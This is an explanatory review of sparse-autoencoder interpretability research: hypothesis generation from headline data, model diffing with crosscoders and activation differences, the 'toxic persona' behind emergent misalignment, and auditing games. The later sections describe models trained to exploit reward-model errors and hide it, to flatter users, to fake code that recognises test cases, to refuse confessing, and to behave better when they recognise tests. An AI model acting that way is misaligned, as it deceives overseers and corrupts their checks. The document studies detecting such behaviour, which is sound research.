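The method needs a set of texts with an outcome for each. One of the paper's datasets comes from Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing headlines. Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded how often they clicked. Movva and colleagues took the most-clicked and least-clicked headlines from each experiment and looked for what distinguished them. They used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 4,400 for the final test.

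The first step uses an OpenAI model to turn each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text. The second step trains an SAE on these embeddings, whereas the SAEs in the detection and steering tests learned from a language model's activations on each token. An earlier paper, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), had trained SAEs on embeddings of abstracts from 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. The dictionary can be small because it only has to cover one kind of text. For the headlines, Movva and colleagues used two SAEs with 288 latents in total.

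The third step selects latents by fitting a regression that uses their activity to predict which headline won. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and the researchers adjust it until 20 latents remain. One latent in the headline study was strongly active on a headline about people who went to rescue a hurt dog and found "A Big Surprise", but only weakly active on one about cable packages.

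In the fourth step, the researchers give a language model (GPT-4o) ten texts on which the latent is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and have it write three descriptions of what sets the first group apart. They keep the description that best matches the latent's activity on 200 texts. In this example, that description was, in short, "mentions being surprised or shocked".

The fifth step tests the description on held-out headlines. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, marks which of them fit it, and the latent plays no further part. The researchers then calculate a separation score:

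S = (average outcome when the concept is present) − (average outcome when it is absent)

For surprise, S was 0.16, which for a yes-or-no outcome means a difference of 16 percentage points. The concept was still a weak predictor on its own, with an AUROC of 0.56. Movva and colleagues counted it as significant because it helped to predict clicks in a regression that included the other 19 hypotheses, at a threshold corrected for 20 tests.

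Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so the wording caused the differences in clicks that weren't due to chance. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so surprise may not be the cause. To find out, a publisher would have to test headlines that differ only in how surprising they sound.

### What gets lost along the way

The latent and its description can come apart, as they often did in the detection tests. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for outcomes between 0 and 1:

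S(description) ≥ S(latent) − (1 − m)/q

The value m is the lower of two shares: the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description. The value q is usually close to 1, because most concepts are absent from most texts. If a latent has a separation score of 0.30, with m at 0.9 and q at 0.95, the formula guarantees that the description will score at least 0.19. If m falls to 0.7, the formula no longer gives any guarantee.

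The guarantee is too weak to help much with headlines. The descriptions had an average accuracy of 0.84, measured by a score that combines the same two shares. At that level, the formula subtracts at least 0.16, and 14 of the 15 significant headline hypotheses had separation scores of 0.16 or less. The evidence for these hypotheses comes from the held-out test.

Better descriptions led to better hypotheses. In a study of restaurant reviews, GPT-4o wrote ten descriptions for each selected latent. One latent's best description, about disputes over bills or refunds, explained about 10% of the variation in star ratings. Its worst, about a restaurant trying to respond to a complaint, explained almost none.

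Movva and colleagues also measured how much predictive information each step loses, as a partial check for missed concepts. For headlines, the AUROC dropped by 0.08 between the original embeddings and the full set of latents, and larger SAEs did not help. The latents therefore missed some information about what makes people click. Researchers can use this check to see that the list of concepts is incomplete, but not to identify the missing ones.

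### How it compared with other methods

The paper has three outside baselines. BERTopic groups similar embeddings into topics, which a language model then labels. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome, asks a language model to describe the network's internal units, and keeps the descriptions that improve the prediction. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples, then more from the examples it gets wrong.

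Movva and colleagues first tested whether each method could recover a known answer. They marked a Wikipedia article as positive if it belonged to any of five topics, which were not given to the methods. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the SAE method scored 0.58, BERTopic 0.48 and the other two 0.15. The SAE method identified episodes of *The Simpsons* almost perfectly, but described a topic covering roads throughout the northeastern United States as New York State routes. Its lead over BERTopic was 0.07 with 15 topics, and only 0.02 in a similar test on bills in Congress. An ordinary topic model is therefore a serious competitor when the answer is a topic.

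The lead was larger on three real datasets: the headlines, Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and speeches in Congress from 2005 to 2007 with the speaker's party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were significant and what each method cost to run on the speeches at January 2025 prices.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Cost | Time |
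|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

NLParam and HypoGeniC cost more because a language model has to read every training text to score their hypotheses. To limit the cost, Movva and colleagues gave them only 20,000 speech excerpts, compared with 114,000 for the SAE. Using one description per latent instead of three cut the SAE method's cost on the speeches to $0.15, and 14 of its 20 hypotheses were significant.

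Three researchers also rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches. By majority vote, 23 of the SAE's 30 were both helpful and easy to interpret. BERTopic came second with seven.

A significant hypothesis can still be redundant or uninteresting. Six of the SAE's 15 hypotheses about restaurant reviews concern bad service or badly behaved staff. In the speeches, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the strongest sign that a speaker was Republican. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so the phrase probably reflects who was running the day's business more than what the party believed. HypoGeniC's hypotheses about reviews predicted ratings slightly better than the SAE's, but some, such as disappointment with the whole experience, nearly restate the rating.

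### How much of the lead comes from the SAE

The SAE method differs from its competitors in several ways, including how it writes and selects descriptions. At the request of ICML reviewers, Movva and colleagues ran three versions of the pipeline without an SAE. In the first, they selected 20 of the 1,536 numbers in the raw embeddings and described those. In the second, they first compressed the embeddings with principal component analysis. The third used the internal units of a small network trained to predict the outcome.

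| Source of the 20 features | Significant hypotheses | Average predictive score | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 of 60 | 0.717 | 0.84 |
| Raw embeddings | 30 of 60 | 0.706 | 0.55 |
| Small network | 27 of 60 | 0.699 | 0.64 |
| Principal components | 23 of 60 | 0.697 | 0.55 |

Even with raw embeddings instead of the SAE, the pipeline found more significant hypotheses than any outside baseline. It found six more than NLParam, and using the SAE added another 15. The SAE hardly improved prediction, but it separated the information into more concepts that a language model could describe accurately, which is what someone looking for hypotheses wants.

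This is good evidence for the SAE, with two reservations. The individual numbers in an embedding usually mean little, so the SAE can easily beat them at producing clear descriptions. Ordinary clusters would be harder to beat, but only BERTopic uses them, and it has a different procedure for writing descriptions. Also, none of the three versions uses a random dictionary, so the results don't show how much the SAE's training contributes.

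The prompting baseline is a bigger concern. Movva and colleagues ran HypoGeniC entirely on GPT-4o-mini, its default, but used the larger GPT-4o to write the SAE's descriptions, so part of the difference may come from the language models. They also argued that prompting scales badly because a language model can read only a few examples at a time, but that limit has loosened considerably since early 2025. Kempf and colleagues' pipeline of prompts later matched an SAE at describing how two models differ. Better language models would also write better descriptions of latents, so repeating the experiment with current models could widen or close the gap.

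### Correlations, clusters and searches

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied SAEs to other kinds of text analysis. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had helped report DeepMind's negative probing results, supervised the work. The team used a Goodfire SAE with 65,536 latents, most already labelled. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and recorded each latent's highest activity in the document.

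The first task was to find surprising correlations, such as a dataset in which all the French texts contain emojis. For each pair of latents i and j, the researchers calculated how much more often the two appear together than chance would predict:

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p is the share of documents in which a latent, or the pair, is active. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always appear together. Two latents that are each active in 1% of documents, and together in 0.8%, score 0.91. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the team kept only pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings.

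In one test, ten texts with artificial pairings, such as Croatian with many emojis, were hidden among 990 ordinary documents. The SAE recovered the pairings. A language model that read all the documents and listed correlations found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the documents. On real internet comments, the SAE linked offensive language with mentions of race, gender and religion. Its pairs also held up better than the baselines' when a language model checked the texts. But a single prompt about a thousand documents is a weak baseline for a task that depends on counting. A stronger baseline would use a cheap language model to tag each document and then count the tags.

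The second task was clustering by a chosen property. The researchers took 1,000 solutions to school maths problems and kept only the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". The resulting clusters differed in style, such as whether a solution used "First" and "Then" or linked its steps with "so" and "since". Both ordinary embeddings and embeddings designed to follow grouping instructions grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or travel.

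To test the clusters, a language model tried to match each solution to its original cluster using only the cluster descriptions. It succeeded for 55% to 75% of the solutions in each SAE cluster and 42% to 98% in each ordinary one. The SAE clusters were less distinct on average, but they answered the researchers' question. The SAE also separated topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style more precisely than the baselines in a set of 960 artificial news paragraphs.

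The third task was to find texts with a property, such as hedging, rather than texts about a subject. On six datasets of 10,000 texts each, the SAE generally matched or beat the alternatives, which included embeddings from OpenAI and Google with a language model expanding the query. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the SAE returned a text that repeated itself, while ordinary embeddings returned one about loops. The SAE did best on texts like the chats it was trained on. Combining it with the strongest baseline worked better than using either alone, so the SAE found some relevant texts that the baseline missed.

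The advantage may not extend to ordinary searches by meaning. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a paper on medical search, SAE versions of embeddings mostly scored below the originals.

### Uptake in the social sciences

Social scientists have begun to build on the method. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines SAE concepts with statistical tests for large numbers of hypotheses. It points out that when an SAE was trained on another body of text, that training has already generated the hypotheses. This is an advantage over improvising hypotheses by rewording a prompt until it gives an interesting answer, which leaves no count of the tests to correct for. A researcher who tests all 65,536 latents of a ready-made SAE has that count, and can require a p-value below 0.05/65,536, or about 0.0000008.

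*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for other variables that the researcher names. In the study of Congress, for example, a researcher could account for whether the speaker was managing the day's business, which might remove the procedural phrases. Conference slides from the NBER, an American economic research organisation, list Movva and colleagues' method among the tools that can help economists generate hypotheses. This interest suggests that the output is useful to people outside interpretability, but citing or extending a method is weaker evidence than repeating its comparisons.

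### Analysing data and analysing a model

The headline study's findings are about headlines and the people who click on them, and the researchers used the embedding model only to represent the text. Jiang and colleagues likewise explain that they interpret data, and that one "reader" model is enough even when a different model wrote the texts.

This limits anyone studying the model that wrote the texts. Suppose a chatbot recognises safety tests and behaves better during them, but never mentions this. A reader model with an SAE might show that the chatbot's answers differ between tests and ordinary use, though a language model could compare the same answers without an SAE. Because the reader model processes only the answers, it could not show that the chatbot recognises the tests.

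Defenders reply that a model's data can still reveal a lot about the model. Jiang and colleagues call this an "underexplored route for model understanding" in *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier forum post about their project. Their best example is Tulu 3, an open model whose training data is public. In 10,000 training examples, the SAE found a link between maths and lists in the prompts and "hope" in the responses. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", which the language-model baseline had not found.

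Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu had learned the habit. It had, and it was most likely to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It even used the phrase on some coding questions, while a chat version of the Llama model from which Tulu was trained never did. The SAE had led them to an unexpected fact about Tulu's behaviour, and the same procedure could expose more harmful habits. But they confirmed the habit by prompting Tulu, without examining its activations, and they could find it only because the phrase was in the training data.

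## Comparing two models

Few developers publish their training data, as Tulu's did, and users often want to know instead how a new model differs from the one it replaces. Ordinary tests measure only the behaviours somebody thought to check. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users too much. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that model diffing, which looks for differences without specifying them in advance, might have caught the problem before release.

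Researchers use SAEs to compare two models in two main ways. They run both models' responses through a separate "reader" model and its SAE, or they train a single dictionary on the activations of both models.

### Comparing what the models write

Jiang and colleagues, who use a reader model, give models A and B the same prompts and calculate for each latent in the reader's SAE

d = (share of A's responses in which it is active) − (share of B's responses in which it is active)

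A language model relabels up to 200 latents with the largest differences, then merges overlapping labels into at most ten hypotheses, such as "A asks more clarifying questions". A language-model judge then checks each response against each hypothesis. To compare one model with several others, the method takes the share of that model's responses that fit a hypothesis and subtracts the highest share among the others.

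The researchers first tested the method on differences they already knew. They had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones, and compared film descriptions from different genres. The top five latents scored an average of 0.8 for tones and 0.75 for genres, on a scale where 1 means the same as the true difference and 0.5 means related to it.

On real models, the method found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. For example, when a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking how many had left "the basket", Grok-4 pointed out the mismatch and worked through the possible readings. The method also found that LLaVA-Next, which was made by training the chatbot Vicuna to handle images, sometimes added stray phrases containing "nobody" or "everybody" to otherwise normal answers, a quirk few people would have written a test for.

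Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE with two baselines. In both, a language model lists the differences between the responses to each prompt. One baseline then summarises the lists in batches, while the other sorts the differences into ten clusters and labels each cluster. The judge confirmed that the SAE's hypotheses had larger frequency differences on average, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. The saving was greatest when many models were compared, because the SAE processes each model's responses only once.

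The cost advantage is fairly convincing. The larger differences are weaker evidence, because the SAE method selects latents by frequency difference and the researchers then scored its hypotheses by frequency difference. The baselines had no such selection step.

### A stronger baseline

Kempf and colleagues, whose pipeline of prompts roughly matched an SAE, improved the clustering baseline. Before grouping the notes, they replaced the models' names with a placeholder so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" would fall into the same group. They then discarded any group in which fewer than 65% of the notes pointed to the same model. They also improved the SAE method by giving the reader model the prompt as well as the response, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

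Both methods generated hypotheses from responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. Without knowing which model the hypothesis named, a judge saw the two responses in random order and decided which fitted the hypothesis better, or whether neither did. The SAE's hypotheses were also reworded so that their phrasing would not affect the scores.

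The researchers compared three pairs of models:

- Qwen 2.5 7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
- Gemma 2 9B and a version fine-tuned to assume that the user is female.
- The stable and preview releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose differences nobody had documented.

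Accuracy, frequency and interestingness were broadly similar for the two methods, but the level of abstraction differed. On a five-point scale from single tokens up to general behaviour, the prompting method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 and the SAE method between 2.4 and 3.5. For example, both detected that the preview version of Gemini used more tables. The prompting method described tables that organise information, while the SAE method described more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw a table in plain text. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the difference between the versions by counting tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's.

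The SAE method did better than prompting in some respects. Its hypotheses about Gemini were 72.3% accurate on average, compared with 63.4% for prompting, and only the SAE method produced an explicit hypothesis that the preview used more mathematical notation. Someone checking for changes in formatting might well prefer it.

The SAE method also missed a very large difference in response length. The fine-tuned Qwen's responses averaged 68 tokens and the original's averaged 496, but only the prompting method reported this. The SAE method probably missed it because each latent responds to what particular tokens express, while length is a property of the whole response. It did report shorter answers from the fine-tuned Gemma, but through a latent connected with the end-of-text marker.

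These results weaken the claim that SAEs find bigger differences than prompting can, but they do not affect all of Jiang and colleagues' case. Kempf and colleagues did not compare costs, and they compared only two models at a time, whereas the SAE had done best when one model was compared with nine others.

### Why a single score can mislead

Kempf and colleagues also criticised the use of frequency difference as a measure of success. Suppose that the judge sees a behaviour in a share f of the prompts, and that the hypothesis names the right model in a share a of those. The hypothesis is then right on fa of all prompts and wrong on f(1 − a). The difference is

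fa − f(1 − a) = f(2a − 1)

so one number combines how common a behaviour is with how reliably it distinguishes the models.

The prompting method's hypothesis that the fine-tuned Qwen gave dangerous advice had a frequency of 0.034 and an accuracy of 1, for a score of 0.034. A hypothesis that applied to every prompt and was right 51.7% of the time would get the same score, because 1 × (2 × 0.517 − 1) is also 0.034. But the first result is much stronger evidence. On 500 prompts, a frequency of 0.034 means 17 cases. Guessing would get all 17 right about once in 131,000 tries, but it would get at least 51.7% of 500 right quite often.

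The table applies the formula to hypotheses that the two methods produced about the fine-tuned Qwen.

| Method | The fine-tuned model… | Accuracy | Frequency | f(2a − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | gives much shorter responses | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.730 |
| Prompting | states false or unsupported information | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.167 |
| SAE | gives potentially harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.160 |
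| SAE | uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 0.074 |
| Prompting | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.034 |
| SAE | promotes aggressive or rapid growth, and uses more pronouns | 82.4% | 3.4% | 0.022 |

By this score, the short responses count more than twenty times as much as the dangerous advice. Someone deciding whether to release the model would probably rank the dangerous advice higher. Jiang and colleagues used a similar measure, so their result is also harder to interpret. Their SAE's larger differences could come from more common behaviours, more reliable hypotheses or both.

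Separate scores have weaknesses too. Three language models rated how interesting each hypothesis was, and gave the SAE's version of the harmful-advice finding 4.33 out of 5 and the blunter prompting version 2.67. Both versions describe much the same problem, so the wording seems to have affected the ratings. The scores also leave out the real differences that both methods missed.

### A difference that did not show

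Both methods detected side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers, but neither detected that the fine-tuned Gemma assumed its users were female.

Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The model did assume a female user when they asked "What should I wear to a wedding?", so the fine-tuning had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out this assumption. They collected 200 responses to each of these prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of the responses assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger check with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

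This failure is therefore weak evidence about whether SAEs are better than prompting. The responses contained almost nothing for either method to find, and different prompts might have changed that. The judge was also unreliable. It treated the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one packing guide for Morocco and as neutral advice in another.

Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption. That is a good reason to look at activations, and it matters most in audits, where researchers search for deliberately hidden objectives.

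### One dictionary for two models

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024 as a way to compare activations directly. It resembles an SAE, but it takes in both models' activations for the same text. Each latent has one activity and two directions, one for each model. For a base model and the chat model that its developers trained from it, the crosscoder rebuilds the activations, apart from a constant, as

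base: z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + z₃b₃ + …

chat: z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + z₃c₃ + …

where z₁ is the first latent's activity, and b₁ and c₁ are its directions in the two models. If only the chat model uses a concept, training should shrink the base direction to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the directions' lengths:

Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖c‖, ‖b‖)]

A latent whose directions in the two models have equal length has a Δ of 0.5, and one with no base direction has a Δ of 1. Researchers label latents with a Δ above 0.9 "chat-only", though chat training did not necessarily add all of them.

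*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that this reading is often wrong. The original crosscoder's sparsity penalty, which is proportional to z(‖b‖ + ‖c‖), can produce false chat-only latents in two ways.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. In a simplified example, the latent's activity stays at 1 and its true contribution to a model's activations has size t. Training picks the length s that minimises

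(t − s)² + λs

and the best choice is t − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Let λ be 0.8. If the concept contributes 1 in the chat model and 0.35 in the base model, the chat direction gets a length of 0.6 and the base direction gets zero. The latent looks chat-only even though the base model represents the concept at about a third of the strength.

The other is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent sarcasm equally. The penalty for one shared latent is z(‖b‖ + ‖c‖). The penalty for a base-only latent and a separate chat-only latent is z‖b‖ + z‖c‖, which is equal, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. If training produces the separate latents, someone reading the dictionary might wrongly conclude that chat training introduced sarcasm.

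Minder and colleagues checked for both problems by measuring how much of each supposedly chat-only latent they could find in the base model's activations. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the original crosscoder's chat-only latents failed this check. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents across a batch of texts. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of directions, so it doesn't push weak ones to zero, and two latents for the same concept count as two toward the fixed number. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the check.

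Many of these were also easy to understand. One responded to false statements by the user, and several responded to different reasons for refusing a request. Another was much more active on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?", so it seemed to respond to questions about the chatbot's own experiences.

The researchers also tested whether the latents affected behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected latents, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Then they measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, all the latents together closed 78% of the gap. The half of the top BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ closed 50%, and the other half closed 6%.

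A much simpler substitution brought the predictions as close to the chat model's as the most chat-specific half of the latents had, or slightly closer. Minder and colleagues copied over the chat model's activations only at the special markers that chat models use to separate the user's messages from the model's. These markers are also where 40% of the chat-only latents were mainly active. This baseline needs no dictionary, and its success limits the claim that the latents capture behaviour. But it doesn't replace the latents, because their purpose is to describe the differences between the models, which the baseline can't do.

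The crosscoder also missed a lot of information about the chat model's behaviour. Over full responses, its reconstruction error contained at least as much of this information as its latents did.

### Subtracting the activations

A still simpler method is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some that had learned false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, subtracted the activations for the first five tokens, and averaged the differences at each position.

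The researchers used Patchscopes to convert these averages into lists of related words. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the averages, which changed what it wrote. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The ten most likely tokens on its list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

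Next, they gave this evidence to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning and could question both models. Agents without the evidence were the baseline.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Broad purpose identified | High grade for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

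Agents given information from the model's internals did far better with a tenth of the questions, which is strong evidence that internals can help. But the help came from the average difference between the two models, and the comparison did not include an SAE or a crosscoder. Anyone who recommends a dictionary for finding the effects of narrow fine-tuning should have to show that it adds something beyond that difference.

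The result also suggests that the test models are too easy a test. The researchers think the traces come from overfitting. Every training text shares a theme, so a model can predict these texts better by always representing that theme, whatever it is reading. When they removed this bias, two of the three models they examined got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts and better at predicting ordinary ones. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker, and when half the text was unrelated, the agents mostly failed. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that produces chatbots, left few or no traces. A method that succeeds on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore fail on the updates that companies release.

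Crosscoders have a different difficulty with narrow fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing training objectives are not sensitive enough to pick up its subtle effects. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which studies hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, suggests this is because a crosscoder learns to rebuild both models' activations and captures the change between them only indirectly. That may be a poor approach when researchers want to find the change itself.

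### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

The best-known result from SAE-based diffing concerns emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

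The team at OpenAI wanted to know what had changed inside the model. They trained one SAE on GPT-4o's activations, with 2.1 million latents, and applied it before and after fine-tuning. The search had four steps:

1. They measured each latent's average activity on 44 prompts that tended to bring out misaligned answers, and calculated how much it had risen after fine-tuning.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents with notable increases, averaged over nine misaligned models.
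3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of responses incoherent.
4. They examined the texts that activated those ten.

The latent with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" latent, ranked only tenth by size of increase. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also distinguished the misaligned models in the study from the others, sometimes before tests of the models' answers revealed a problem.

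Bad advice about cars has little obvious connection with crime, but fine-tuning on it seems to have strengthened a kind of character that the model already represented. In Peng and colleagues' terms, the persona was an unknown concept that appeared on a list produced by the SAE. But the team already knew that the models were misaligned. They chose prompts that showed the misalignment and kept the latents that could cause it. They were using the method to explain a known difference, which is easier than noticing one that nobody suspected.

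The search compared the latents only with one another. An obvious alternative is to steer with the average difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. This alternative is a serious one because, in Anthropic's work on test awareness, a direction from a single pair of prompts did at least as well as SAEs. However, the direction would have no label, so someone would still have to work out what it meant.

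Wang and colleagues also found a clue that required no access to activations. When they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for incorrect answers, its written reasoning sometimes described the model as having a "bad boy persona" or used names such as "AntiGPT". A person reading this could have guessed that a persona was involved. GPT-4o, however, doesn't write out its reasoning in this way.

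*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) later built on the same search. It ranks latents by how much their activity changes and takes the top 200 in each direction for each subject. The researchers then choose among these by hand, favouring latents with labels about jailbreaks, toxic content, manipulation or mockery. This is a sensible way to study a known problem, but it will tend to leave out causes that don't look like misbehaviour.

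### Models with different architectures

Most new models are not fine-tuned versions of old ones, so subtracting activations usually isn't possible. Two unrelated models can have activation vectors of different lengths, and the same position means something different in each vector. A crosscoder can still compare the models, because it learns a separate set of directions for each one.

Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply crosscoders to such pairs. A standard crosscoder tends to learn shared latents, since those help rebuild both models' activations. They therefore divided the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents, and blocked each exclusive latent from contributing to the other model. They also had to match tokens between the models, which split text differently.

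Researchers comparing Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Unsteered, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Amplifying the latent produced propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. A latent in Llama had a similar effect on claims of American superiority. Earlier research had led them to expect such political differences, but they were not expecting the latent for refusing copyright requests that they found in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. When they amplified it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

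Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers picked out the latents with worrying labels and checked them by steering, and they recommend the method only as a first screen. The results also varied between training runs. The latent for Communist Party alignment appeared in all three runs of the main version, but the one for American superiority appeared in only two, so an auditor who trained a single crosscoder could have missed it.

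Their baselines were all other crosscoders. On artificial data with known answers, the divided dictionary recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but usually with more false alarms. On Llama and Qwen, the standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Communist Party latent. These results are evidence for the new design over the old one, but they don't show whether either is better than reading the models' answers. Censorship and copyright refusals both appear in a model's answers if the prompts touch on those subjects. Kempf and colleagues' prompting method works on any two models regardless of architecture, so researchers could run it on the same pairs to see how many of these differences it finds.

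## Auditing models for hidden objectives and faults

An auditor often has no earlier version of a model to compare it with and does not know whether anything is wrong with it. SAEs seem well suited to this situation because a latent might reveal a goal that never appears in the model's answers. Despite their discouraging probing results, Smith and colleagues counted auditing among the method's few "signs of life".

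Researchers can score an audit only if they know the right answer, so they usually plant the fault themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams who have not been told about it try to find it.

### A planted objective and the search for its source

Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They built it around systematic errors in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. A chatbot can learn to exploit these errors. The researchers taught their model about a set of them, trained it to exploit some, and then trained it to conceal what it was doing.

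Three of the four teams discovered the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their techniques included SAEs, attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective, and analysis of the data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, failed.

The game showed that an audit can work, but it couldn't show how much SAEs contributed, because the successful teams had several advantages at once. Also, only four teams took part and one failed, so even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the team with the least access would be the one to fail.

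SAEs were useful in the game partly because auditors could use them to search the training data. An auditor who notices a suspicious latent can look up the documents that activate it, which may explain where the behaviour came from. Semantic search does a similar job without an SAE. It converts each document and the auditor's query into embeddings, then returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Semantic search proved a good baseline in the paper's follow-up tests, and Marks later cited this as a reason to expect less from interpretability in general.

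An SAE could still have one advantage over semantic search, because its list of active latents might suggest what to search for. Semantic search requires a query, so the auditor must already suspect something. But an auditor can also get ideas by talking to the model or by running a long list of worrying topics through the search. Neither method of searching the data will help if the data contain no trace of the fault or the developer keeps them private.

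### Faults in a dataset

Auditors can also use SAEs to find spurious correlations, which are accidental patterns in a dataset. One example is the question-mark latent that DeepMind's team found in its harmful-intent data. The harmful and harmless prompts also differed in other formatting details, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team rewrote the data to remove these differences.

In this case, the tool changed what the researchers did. Smith and colleagues write that without the cleaning, their linear probes would presumably have learned the accidental patterns too and done worse on new kinds of prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar patterns with an ordinary probe, and Smith and colleagues thought they could plausibly have found theirs without SAEs as well, given more time.

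The benefit may therefore have been speed, which neither team measured. Speed is still useful when someone has already trained the SAE, as DeepMind had for Gemma 2. A team without an SAE would probably do better to start with the probe.

### Success rates by tool

Human auditing games are expensive, and the players can't play again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead, which let them repeat the game thousands of times with different tools.

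The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one version flattered every user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, at two strengths. The weaker training had the model imitate evasive answers, and the stronger training also penalised confessions. These combinations gave 56 models.

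The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each condition had 16 runs per model, for 896 runs in all.

| Agent's additional tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
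|---|---|---|
| Batches of plain text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose first words the tool supplies ("prefilling") | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| One of the same three techniques, without the automatic batches | No | 34.5–35.0% |
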